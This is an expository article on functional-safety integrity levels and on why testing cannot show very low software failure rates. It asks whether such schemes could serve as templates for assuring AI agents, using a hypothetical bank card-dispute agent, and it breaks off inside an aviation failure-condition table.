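# Safety integrity levels and design assurance levels as templates for AI agent assurance

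## AI agents and the vocabulary of functional safety

A safety integrity level is a grade that engineers give to a protective function in a plant, machine or vehicle. The grade rises with the harm that could result if the function fails, and a higher grade requires developers to specify, build and check the equipment more strictly. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set out four such levels in IEC 61508, its general standard for safety systems that contain electronics and software. ISO (2018) describes ISO 26262, which has its own grades, as an adaptation of IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Developers of aircraft software work to the design assurance levels of DO-178C. Here, "integrity level" refers to all three kinds of grade.

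Safety integrity levels and design assurance levels come from the discipline of functional safety. IEC (2004), a basic guide to the IEC's standard, defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. For example, a thermal sensor that cuts the power before a motor's windings overheat provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation on the windings protects against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not have to respond to an input.

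Firms have begun to let software built on large language models take actions as well as write text. Nobody can read such a model the way an engineer reads a circuit diagram, so a firm that wants to rely on one must decide what other evidence is enough. Integrity-level schemes are a natural place to look for a template, since they grew out of a similar difficulty with ordinary software.

### The parts of an agent

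An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools to complete a task. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of such systems at work, uses a similar definition and adds that the agent plans and acts over multiple iterations, using the result of each step to choose the next.

The model is a trained network that produces text, and a firm often rents it from an outside supplier. The prompt is the instructions, written in ordinary language, that the firm gives the model on every run. Tools are conventional software that the model can call, for instance to post a refund to an account. Permissions are the limits that the surrounding software places on those tools. The tests are the cases the firm tries the agent on before release, along with rules for scoring the results. They are not part of the running agent, but they provide much of the evidence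 an approver has. A sentence in the prompt that forbids refunds above $200 works only if the model follows it, whereas a permission that sets the same limit in the refund tool's code holds whatever the model produces.

A hypothetical bank uses an agent to handle 10,000 disputed card payments a day. The agent reads customers' messages and account records, issues refunds up to a limit, freezes cards and changes contact details. A wrong refund costs the bank some money. A wrongly frozen card may leave a customer abroad with no way to pay for a hotel. A wrongly changed phone number is worse, because the bank's security codes may go to a thief. At this volume, an error that occurs in one case out of 10,000 happens about once a day, and one that occurs in one case out of a million about once every hundred days.

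If the agent only drafted replies, a clerk would read each draft before anything happened, but here the refund goes out before anyone checks it. Someone at the bank therefore has to decide in advance whether the agent may act alone, with which tools, and on what evidence. The bank also cannot assume that the agent will refer hard cases to a person. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* sent email, ran shell commands and managed files on their own, but could not reliably recognize when a task exceeded their competence or when they should defer to their owner. A better agent might recognize these cases, but the bank would need evidence that it does.

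### Harm, hazard, fault, failure and demand

The table simplifies definitions from IEC 61508. Some are from the 2010 edition, as reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which adopts the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 unchanged. The rest follow IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), an earlier draft of the standard's part on definitions.

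| Term | Meaning | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury, or damage to health, property or the environment; for the bank, also loss of money | A customer loses her savings |
| Hazard | A state of the system that can lead to harm | Her account carries a thief's phone number |
| Fault | A condition that can make a function fail | The prompt has no rule for verifying a new number |
| Failure | The event in which a function does not do what it must | The agent enters the thief's number |
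| Demand | An occasion on which a function has to act | The thief's message arrives |
| Random failure | A hardware failure from physical degradation | A worn disk in a server stops working |
| Systematic failure | A failure with a cause in specification, design or build, which goes away only if someone changes one of them | The refund tool reads yen as dollars, every time |

The first five rows describe one sequence of events. The fault may remain in the prompt for months before a demand arrives. Then the function fails, a hazard exists, and harm follows some hours later. The bank can intervene at several points. For example, a one-day hold on large transfers after any change of phone number leaves the fault in place but gives the customer time to notice.

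Counting loss of money as harm stretches the official definition, but it has some support. IEC's 2004 guide allows IEC 61508 to be used for systems that protect against serious economic loss, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) counts monetary assets among the things that safety protects. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a grave hazard can still carry a low risk if it hardly ever leads to harm.

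Sources define "fault" differently. Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides on safety systems, *Failures and Failure Classification*, define a failure as an event at a point in time and a fault as the state of the item afterwards. In IEC's draft, a fault is a possible cause of failure, and a design fault can exist before anything has failed. IEC's usage suits software better because an error in the code is present from the time it is written.

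Lundteigen and Rausand treat failure as always relating to a required function. Their example is a shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds. If it takes 16, it has failed, even though it closed. By this standard, nobody can say whether an AI agent has failed unless someone has written down what it must do.

The number of demands depends on the function. The card-dispute agent as a whole faces 10,000 a day, but the function that stops thieves from changing contact details faces one only when a thief tries, perhaps 20 times a day. IEC's draft separates functions that must act no more than about once a year, for which engineers estimate the probability of failure per demand, from those that must act more often, for which they estimate dangerous failures per hour. An emergency shutdown system in a chemical plant may wait years for its first real demand, much longer than any function of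 the bank's agent.

### Random and systematic failures

The case for integrity levels rests on the difference between random and systematic failure. Parts wear at different rates, so nobody can predict when a particular relay will stop working. But across equipment with many components, random hardware failures occur at a rate that engineers can predict with reasonable accuracy and use in calculations. IEC's draft gives this as a major difference from systematic failures, which "cannot be accurately predicted" because the events that lead to them are hard to foresee.

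A systematic failure follows deterministically from its cause. Lundteigen and Rausand's examples include a valve installed in the wrong direction, programming errors and inadequate specifications. A new valve of the same model will also fail if it is installed the same way. Khlaaf's software example is a race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly access the same variable. Code does not wear out, and she reports that software safety engineers therefore treat its failures as systematic.

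This mattered less when protective functions consisted of relays and switches. IEC's (2022) overview of the standard says that designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures, and that safety integrity levels exist because systematic failures are important. It also cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems. The primary cause was in the specification in 44 percent of them, in design and implementation in 15 percent, and in installation and commissioning in 6 percent, so about two thirds of the failures were already built in when the equipment entered service. The sample is small, but wrong specifications were the largest single problem in it, and they are hard to detect from component failure rates.

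Random and systematic failures are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. A systematic fault causes a failure only under a triggering condition, and Lundteigen and Rausand concede that if the condition occurs at random, one can argue that the failure does too. AI agents add a further complication because the same agent can behave differently on the same input from one run to the next. This variation is not random failure in the standards' sense, since no component has degraded, but whether engineers may treat it as random failure is disputed.

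### What an integrity level is

Engineers can therefore calculate only part of the chance that a protective function will fail, and that part is not the one that matters for software. Integrity levels give them a way to proceed when nobody can show the failure rate. Engineers grade the function by the harm that would follow if it failed, and the grade sets the rigor of the work, meaning the number, strictness and independence of the development and checking activities. The scheme assumes that more rigorous work leaves fewer dangerous faults behind.

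IEC's guide illustrates the procedure with a machine whose rotating blade sits under a hinged cover that operators lift to clean the blade. A hazard analysis establishes that when the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and a brake must stop the blade within one second. A risk assessment then establishes how reliable this protective function must be. That depends on whether a failure would sever the operator's hand or only bruise it, and on whether operators lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month. In the example, the function needs to meet safety integrity level 2 of 4.

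The grade belongs to the function, not to the machine or its microprocessor, and it covers everything the function needs in order to work, which here means the switch on the cover, the circuit, the motor and the brake. The bank could write a requirement of the same form: when a message asks for new contact details, the system shall change them only after the account holder has confirmed the request through the old details. It could then assess how bad a failure of that function would be, and do the same separately for refunds and card freezes.

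### Capability levels and autonomy scales

Writers on AI use numbered levels for two other purposes, and a reader could easily take either for an integrity level.

Capability levels grade what a system can do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades agents on five levels according to their abilities in perception, reasoning, planning, action and adaptation, and compares successive levels to assistants, junior operators, senior operators and managers. Its framework separates an agent's capability level from the autonomy an organization allows it, so the capability assessment informs the decision about autonomy but does not determine it.

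Autonomy scales grade how much a system does without people. The scale in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) runs from restricted autonomy, where a system can carry out a single automated task, to full autonomy, where it performs all tasks without oversight or control. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines its five levels by the role left to the user and treats autonomy as a design decision. It describes how an example agent would handle the same request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, at each level while the model's capability stays the same. In practice, though, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to the review *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

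Neither kind of scale is based on the harm that follows when one function fails. Suppose the bank limited its agent to one automated task, changing phone numbers on request. That agent would sit at the bottom of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, with restricted autonomy, yet one failure could still empty an account. An agent that summarized the day's news for the bank's staff, on any subject and with nobody checking, would rank higher but could do far less damage. Capability and autonomy do affect the risk, because they affect how often an agent errs and whether a person is there to catch the error. For that reason, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want autonomy levels to guide the choice of oversight. But the two grades don't measure how much a customer could lose because of a wrong phone number.

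### The question of equivalent assurance

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose the bank assigns its agent a rigor tier based on the harm its functions could do, and each higher tier sets stricter requirements for the prompts, tools and tests. Would the highest tier justify as much confidence in the agent as the highest safety integrity level does in a plant's shutdown system?

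"Equivalent" could mean that the bank performs the same kinds of activity as a safety engineer, such as writing requirements, having independent reviewers check the work, and linking every requirement to a test. A determined bank could probably arrange that within a year. The word could also mean that the activities give equally good grounds for believing that dangerous failures are rare. That is much harder to establish, and it is what the cardholder cares about. Khlaaf warns that safety terminology without the rigor it implies can create a false sense of assurance. A "SIL 3" certificate for the dispute agent would be an example if only the paperwork matched.

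The second meaning will probably cause trouble. The technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted notes that mature functional safety standards do not yet cover AI technology and that some forbid it. Engineers know a good deal about avoiding systematic failures in software built from a specification, but a machine-learning system's behavior comes largely from data. Khlaaf argues that the design of such a model determines how it learns but not what it will learn, so rigor in the design may not carry over to the behavior.

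However, the model is only one part of an agent. The refund tool and its limits are ordinary code, so the established methods apply to them with little change. The same technical report also aims to extend the list of measures against systematic failure to AI. Anyone claiming equivalence would have to establish how much of the bank's risk lies in the parts the established methods cover, and whether any amount of rigor can make up for the rest.

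## Why very low software failure rates cannot be shown by testing

For some software, engineers can run the program, count the failures and compare the result with the rate that the hazard allows. If they could do this for all software, they would have little need of integrity levels. But testing flight control software to the failure rates that regulators expect would take many thousands of years, which is the main argument for judging software by how people built it.

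### The 3/n bound

Suppose a program fails on a fixed proportion p of the inputs it receives in use, and a tester draws n inputs at random from the same mix. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A program that fails on one input in 100 has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 tests in a row. A tester who sees 300 tests pass without a failure can therefore claim with some confidence that p is below 1 percent, because a program with a higher failure rate would pass all 300 less than one time in 20.

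The general rule comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms, which gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A run of n failure-free trials thus supports the claim that p is below 3/n at 95 percent confidence. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. The 95 percent figure means that a program with p above 3/n would pass all n trials at most about 5 percent of the time. It is not the probability that this particular program is good, which also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

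The last column of the table treats each hour of running as one trial, as engineers do for software that works continuously.

| Claimed upper limit on p | Clean trials, 95% confidence | Clean trials, 99% confidence | Time for one copy at 95%, at one trial an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 300 | 460 | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 | 125 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 years |
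| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 342 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million | 34,000 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 342,000 years |

The claims in the upper rows can be tested quickly if the trials are short. A plant's shutdown function that is allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000 needs 3,000 simulated demands without a failure, about as many cases as the bank's agent handles in seven hours. But each further tenfold reduction in the claimed failure rate requires ten times as many trials. A failure also sets testing back if the developers change the code to fix it, because all the failure-free trials so far were run on the old version.

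Thomas (2003), in *Issues in Safety Assurance*, argued that even an exceptional testing effort is unlikely to show a failure rate better than 10⁻⁴ per hour at 99 percent confidence. Showing that rate takes 46,000 hours of testing without a failure, or a little over five years. For functions that work continuously, SIL 1, the lowest level in IEC 61508, requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. Thomas therefore concluded that testing cannot give reasonable assurance even of SIL 1.

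### Butler and Finelli's test times

Littlewood (2000) argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that a failure rate is a suitable measure for software even though software failures are systematic. The fault is deterministic, but nobody knows when an input that triggers it will next arrive, so engineers still need a probability.

In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli modeled a program that receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with the same small probability p. The chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very nearly 1 − e^(−Kpt). A hardware component that fails at a constant rate of Kp per hour follows the same formula, so the statistics used in hardware life tests also apply to this program. Butler and Finelli note that the tester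 would need even more data if p changed over time.

Butler and Finelli's target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a 10-hour mission, or an average of one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours. In a life test, engineers run several copies at once, replace any that fail, and stop after a chosen number of failures. With one copy, the average wait for the first failure is 1,141,550 years. Ten copies reduce this to 114,155 years, and 10,000 copies to 114 years. Butler and Finelli say fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that test budgets rarely cover more than ten copies.

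Stopping at the first failure would also tell the tester very little about the failure rate, since that failure may come early or late by chance. If the tester sets the pass mark so that a system that meets the target fails the test only 5 percent of the time, a system ten times worse than the target has a more than 50 percent chance of passing. Waiting for three failures cuts that chance to about 1 percent, but takes 342 years with 10,000 copies. The 3/n bound leads to the same 342 years, because it requires 3 × 10¹⁰ hours without a failure.

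The target is severe. Littlewood gives the requirement for flight controls as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, which is ten times looser, but testing to that level would still take 34 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli exempt only very slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time, and they doubt that having separate teams write several versions of the software solves the problem.

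### Finding and fixing bugs

Developers normally find a bug, remove it and test again, and the gaps between failures usually grow longer. A reliability growth model fits a curve to these gaps and extrapolates it to the latest version, so testers do not have to run that version for long.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one of its programs, A1, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the removal of one bug, 0.0026 after three and 0.00077 after six. A straight line through the logarithms of the six values has a slope of −1.415, so each removal divides the failure probability by about four. To meet the 10-hour target at ten inputs a second, the program must fail on no more than 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its inputs. The line drops below that level after 23 removals. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs,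 and at a tenth of a second per test it would take 340,000 years on average to find. For the other five programs, the corresponding bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

These figures assume that the straight line continues for more than eleven orders of magnitude beyond the data, and the data give little reason to expect that. Between the third and sixth removals, A1's failure rate fell by a factor of only about 1.5 per bug, so the real search would probably take even longer.

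Littlewood found similar diminishing returns in the debugging of a command and control system. After 6,380 seconds of testing, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds. Nearly twelve times as much testing raised it less than fourfold, to 1,054 seconds. Faults that common inputs trigger tend to appear early, and developers remove them. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing one improves the program less. Littlewood cites data that Adams collected on IBM systems, in which about a third of the faults would each appear roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

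A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the earlier history contains no information about the latest fix. For safety-critical software, Littlewood therefore recommends treating the repaired program as a new one and counting only failure-free running since the fix, so the 3/n bound applies again.

### Prior belief and operating history

Assessors usually know who wrote a program and how, and perhaps how similar programs have behaved. Bayes' rule combines prior beliefs based on this knowledge with test results. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used it in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* to examine what a test without failures can add to those beliefs.

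If an assessor initially regards every failure rate as equally credible, then after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t failure-free hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a program that has run for a year without failure has an even chance of doing so for another year. Littlewood quotes this result from the 1993 paper. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of a million more is about one in 1,000. An assessor who is still confident of a million hours must have got nearly all of that confidence from something other than the test.

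Littlewood and Strigini examined possible sources of evidence, including debugging trends, design redundancy and good engineering practice. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they report that each kind of argument reached a limit as the requirement became stricter. Combining the arguments allowed stronger claims, but these often fell several orders of magnitude short of what real applications needed.

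Operating history can add much more evidence, but only after the system is in use. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year with the same software, ten years without a failure amounts to 30 million hours, enough to support a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour at 95 percent confidence. Supporting a claim of 10⁻⁹ would take the same fleet a thousand years. Littlewood and Strigini (2022) readily grant in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* that some critical aircraft systems have extraordinarily good records. But certifiers have to decide before the aircraft first carry passengers, when those records don't yet exist.

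### Where testing is enough

The lowest failure rate an assessor can claim for software, and with how much confidence, depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it. Writers often cite Littlewood and Strigini for a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, below which no one can assure software, but in 2011 the two denied having set one.

The primary protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which runs on about 100,000 lines of code, was originally supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Experts who weighed the development process, the code analysis and the tests agreed that the evidence supported only one in 1,000. According to Littlewood, a reassessment of the whole plant's safety found that one in 1,000 was good enough, partly because a simpler hard-wired system backed up the software. Engineers later used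 statistical testing to demonstrate that rate with high confidence.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that more software belongs in this class than engineers assume. At Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, where he worked, an automated test environment ran 320 cases per second on each processor core against a control algorithm already in service. Showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per test with 99 percent confidence requires about 4.61 million tests without a failure, which a 32-core machine would finish at that speed in under eight minutes. If the software takes only three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags, it has about 134 million possible inputs, and the same machine can try them all within a day. For a monitor that must shut something down under certain conditions, testers may be able to try every input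 that calls for a shutdown even when they cannot try all the others.

He also thinks that refusing to give a number does harm. In his example, an accident happens if a mechanical part fails, with probability 10⁻⁵, or if the software and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup fails with probability 10⁻². Engineers who enter an absurdly low figure such as 10⁻³¹ for the software will conclude that the first mechanical part is the main danger and spend their money on it. But if the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the software, the joint failure has a probability of 10⁻⁴, which makes it ten times more likely than the failure of that part.

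Ashmore's case is convincing for small programs that respond to separate demands. He acknowledges that it weakens for real-time software, where testing is measured in hours and 4.61 million hours stretches "the bounds of plausibility". Testers also need an automatic way to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Littlewood and Strigini made the related point in 2011 that once fast computers make millions of simulated tests practical, the main doubt is whether the test equipment and its scoring are correct. Ashmore's tests also cannot reveal mistakes in the requirements, the largest group of causes in the Health and Safety Executive's sample.

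### Claims from past operation

Many firms would rather cite software's years of past operation than test it again. An annex to IEC 61508 lists how many failure-free demands or hours they need for each SIL. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe a client who wants to use an operating system in a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 10⁸ hours without a failure of that function. SIL 3 requires fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, so 3 × 10⁷ hours would be enough at 95 percent confidence, and the client has more than three times that.

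Ladkin and Littlewood nevertheless reject the claim. The formula (1 − p)ⁿ holds only for independent trials with a constant p. An operating system retains information as it runs, so a single trial has to be the whole run from start-up to shutdown, including all inputs and their relative timing. Almost no such run will occur twice. The claim also requires that the logs contain every failure and that future inputs have exactly the same distribution as past ones.

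Even a small difference between the old inputs and the new ones can matter. For example, some software has a maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on and in which the critical function stops working properly. If that combination is absent from the logs of normal use but sometimes occurs in the new installation, the software will sometimes fail there, even though the inputs otherwise match. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals in any way. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended.

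The practitioners Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* for abandoning software failure rates altogether. One of their examples is a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would run without failure for 35,040 hours, through 28 February 2020, and fail the next day. Another is a counter that works 65,535 times and then wraps to zero, so the next run is certain to fail.

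In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) replies that neither example meets the conditions for the formula. The runs with the counter are not independent, and the date is an input that the tester never sampled. A device that shuts down a nuclear reactor can meet the conditions, because engineers can reset its whole memory after each use so that every demand is an independent trial. Ladkin is right about the statistics, but Daniels and Tudor have a practical point. A tester must know that the date matters before sampling it, and the developer in the GPS case did not know what his program depended on. All three agree that nobody should simply look up a number in the annex.

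### Whether process can stand in for measurement

Butler and Finelli saw two possible responses but liked neither. One was to relax the requirements until testing could show that software met them, and the other was to stop trying to measure failure rates. Thomas chose the first, and wanted regulators to allow higher failure rates and abandon SILs. Current practice is closer to the second. A SIL comes with a target failure rate, but Ladkin and Littlewood point out that IEC 61508 does not require developers to demonstrate that the software meets its share of that target. The standard recommends development methods instead. DO-178C, in a passage that Daniels and Tudor quote, includes a warning that a software level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate".

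The arithmetic supports this position's claim that testing before service cannot establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but not the idea that good process can. Littlewood accepts that good practice is necessary for extremely reliable software but finds "no evidence that it is sufficient". He adds that even plenty of data on a process would show only how reliable its products are on average, and the next product might be worse.

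Daniels and Tudor appeal to nearly 30 years of good experience with DO-178B and DO-178C. Littlewood and Strigini replied in 2022 that using this experience as evidence would require showing that most systems built to the standard achieved 10⁻⁹ and did so because of the standard. Only then could one estimate the probability that the next aircraft's software will do the same. They expect that this estimate alone would still leave too high a chance of catastrophic failure over the life of an aircraft type, though testing and early operation could reduce that chance.

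Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that reviews and proofs may also be evidence about the probability that a program has no faults at all, rather than about its failure rate. Careful work might raise this probability from 50 to 90 percent, which is a real gain, but it would not show how often the program will fail if it does have faults. They also found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still had not agreed on what building to a given SIL entitles anyone to claim.

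Experiments cannot easily show that a development method achieves very low failure rates. To show that one method yields software that fails once in 10⁹ hours and a cheaper one yields software that fails once in 10⁷, researchers would have to measure both failure rates, which requires the same test times that make testing the product infeasible. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can compare methods only at low or moderate reliability, so anyone who relies on the results at higher levels is extrapolating.

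## How a hazard is turned into a level in three standards

All three standards require more careful work where a failure would do more harm, but they base the level on different facts about the hazard. IEC 61508 grades a protective function by how much it must reduce a risk. In ISO 26262, the level depends on how severe the injury is likely to be, how common the dangerous driving situation is, and whether the driver could still avoid harm. In aviation, the basic level depends only on the worst outcome of a failure.

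Redmill's *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* compares three standards in use in 2000. It draws the process as a bow tie, in which the risk assessment narrows to a single level and that level widens into requirements for how developers work. Each standard derived the level differently.

### IEC 61508: how much risk a function must remove

The procedure in IEC 61508 begins with the risks posed by a plant and its ordinary control system. Assessors compare each risk with a tolerable limit. If the risk is too high, engineers can redesign the plant or add a safety function, such as a shutdown that closes a valve when pressure rises. The SIL belongs to that function and expresses how dependably it must work, so nobody can give a pump a SIL without knowing which hazard it protects against. Redmill therefore objects to phrases such as "a SIL 3 pump".

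The standard has separate scales for functions that rarely act and functions that act often. The table takes its per-demand bands from *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a set of slides from the 61508 Association, and its hourly bands from Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements*, which reproduces them from the standard.

| SIL | Failures per demand, if demands come at most once a year | Factor by which the function reduces the risk | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands are more frequent or continuous |
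|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Abrahamsen (2010) gives a safety valve deep in a subsea oil well as an example of low demand, since it stays open until something goes wrong. A car's brakes are an example of high demand. The low-demand and high-demand scales meet at one demand a year. At that rate, a function that fails on one demand in 1,000 fails on average once in 1,000 years. Redmill explains that the standard treats a year as roughly 10,000 hours, so this is about 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. The upper limit of SIL 3 is one failure in 1,000 demands on the low-demand scale and 10⁻⁷ failures per hour on the high-demand scale.

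As an illustration, suppose that the pressure in a chemical reactor would burst the vessel 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years, if nothing intervened. The plant's owner is prepared to tolerate 2 × 10⁻⁵ bursts a year, or one in 50,000 years. The shutdown function may therefore miss only this fraction of its demands:

2 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ 0.05 = 4 × 10⁻⁴

That is one failure in 2,500 demands, which falls in the band for SIL 3.

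Engineers can use layer of protection analysis to divide the risk reduction among several protections. If they fit a mechanical relief valve that prevents nine bursts out of ten, only 0.005 bursts a year are left for the shutdown function to prevent. That function may then fail on 4 × 10⁻³ of its demands, and SIL 2 is enough. Part 5 of the IEC standard includes this method, along with a severity matrix for assessors who work with categories instead of numbers. Redmill warns that such calculations need a very strong argument that the plant and its protection fail independently. A power cut that both starts the pressure rise and disables the shutdown would invalidate the result.

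Assessors must also choose the right scale. A function that acts 20 times a day and fails on the same one demand in 2,500 will fail about once every 125 days, or 3 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour. That is more than 30 times the maximum rate allowed even for SIL 1.

The calculation is less exact than it looks because both of its inputs are hard to establish. To use the low-demand scale, assessors must show that the plant creates a dangerous demand no more than once a year, or about 10⁻⁴ times an hour. Redmill puts this rate at the very limit of practical testing and sees no obvious way to justify it unless many copies of the plant have already been running. The other input, the tolerable rate, is a judgment that may change. British law requires owners to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, but nobody knows what is practicable until designers have compared the options and their costs, which happens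 some time after the SIL has been written into the specification.

The hourly rates count only dangerous failures, so analysts must also decide which failures are dangerous. Redmill's example is a system that detects fires and smothers them with a chemical agent. Missing a fire is clearly dangerous, but a false alarm in a crowded nightclub could cause a stampede, and releasing the agent when there is no fire could injure people in the room. Analysts therefore need to consider the hazards that the system creates as well as the one it is meant to remove.

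The result is a required SIL. Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish it from the claimed SIL, which rests on design, analysis and tests before installation, and from the achieved SIL, which rests on operating experience. Because the target failure rates mainly cover hardware, the SIL also comes with rules against systematic failures. Redmill thinks developers could look up those rules directly from the target rate, which would make the SIL a convenient but unnecessary shorthand.

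### ISO 26262: injury, exposure and control

Most dangerous failures in a car happen while someone is driving it, and the driver may be able to prevent a crash. In 1994, the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association published an early scheme for car software that graded failures only by how far the occupants could still control the vehicle. The association thought the eventual outcome of a failure was too speculative to grade. As Redmill describes it, a failure that made the car uncontrollable was level 4, one that only distracted the driver was level 1, and a nuisance was level 0.

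ISO 26262 keeps controllability and adds severity, which is the extent of the injuries, and exposure, which is the probability of being in a driving situation where the failure would be dangerous.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
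| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | | High probability | |

The standard has a lookup table for combining the classes, but adding the three class numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A total of 6 or less means QM ("quality management"), for which ordinary quality procedures are enough and the standard adds no safety requirements. A hazard in class 0 on any of the three factors has no ASIL either. Of the 36 remaining combinations, 18 lead to QM and only one leads to ASIL D.

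Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, applied the procedure to a car's brakes for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. They identified nine hazards and wrote 201 driving scenarios, which varied the speed, road surface, road shape, maneuver, traffic and whether pedestrians were present. For each hazard, they estimated the exposure to each scenario, worked out what crash could follow, and judged its severity and controllability. They then assigned the hazard the highest ASIL from any scenario. They left out icy roads because low exposure would have given those scenarios a lower ASIL than similar ones on wet or snowy roads.

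Unintended yaw is a hazard in which the car turns when the driver has not steered. A faulty brake controller could cause it by braking the wheels on only one side. Suppose this happens at medium speed in heavy traffic, where cars often are (E4), and a resulting crash could kill (S3). If the steering still works and drivers can normally correct the turn (C2), the class numbers add up to 9 and the hazard has ASIL C. If the steering itself causes the turn, drivers cannot use it to recover, so controllability becomes C3, the total rises to 10, and the hazard has ASIL D. These classes are illustrative, but Becker and colleagues also note that unintended yaw may have a lower ASIL as a brake hazard than as a steering hazard.

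The injury is the same in both cases. Becker and colleagues stress that a low ASIL does not mean a hazard is less severe, since it may reflect only low exposure or good controllability. Assessors assume that the brake controller fails and ask what would happen next, so the probability of that failure does not affect the level.

*Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016) shows how far exposure and controllability can lower a level. A driver leaves a highway by a tightly curved ramp with adaptive cruise control on, and the radar cannot detect traffic around the bend well enough to slow the car safely. The car may hit the one ahead, a collision rated S3. The standard's examples rate leaving a highway by a ramp as E2 and losing a driver-assistance system as C0 or C1. The total is at most 6, so a potentially fatal crash rates only QM in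 this scenario, though another scenario may still raise the hazard's final level.

Van Eikema Hommes doubts that evidence supports such a favorable controllability class. Measuring controllability properly would require trials with a representative sample of drivers and the actual controls, but assessors choose the ASIL early in development, when the controls usually don't exist yet. Exposure ratings also often come from expert estimates, and people are bad at estimating how often rare events happen. Van Eikema Hommes therefore recommends using severity alone where no valid statistics exist. Some people in the industry object to the cost, while others reply that mass production would spread it over many cars.

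### DO-178C and ARP4754: the worst outcome

Aviation already does much of what Van Eikema Hommes recommends. DO-178C covers software development after the software's level has been assigned. Engineers assign that level earlier under ARP4754, a guideline for developing aircraft systems, using safety assessment methods from its companion, ARP4761. They consider how each function of the aircraft could fail and classify the resulting failure condition by its effects on the aircraft, crew and passengers. The last column gives the usual limits for large airliners.

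| Failure condition | Typical effect | Level | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | A | 10⁻⁹ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injuries to some passengers | B | 10⁻⁷ |
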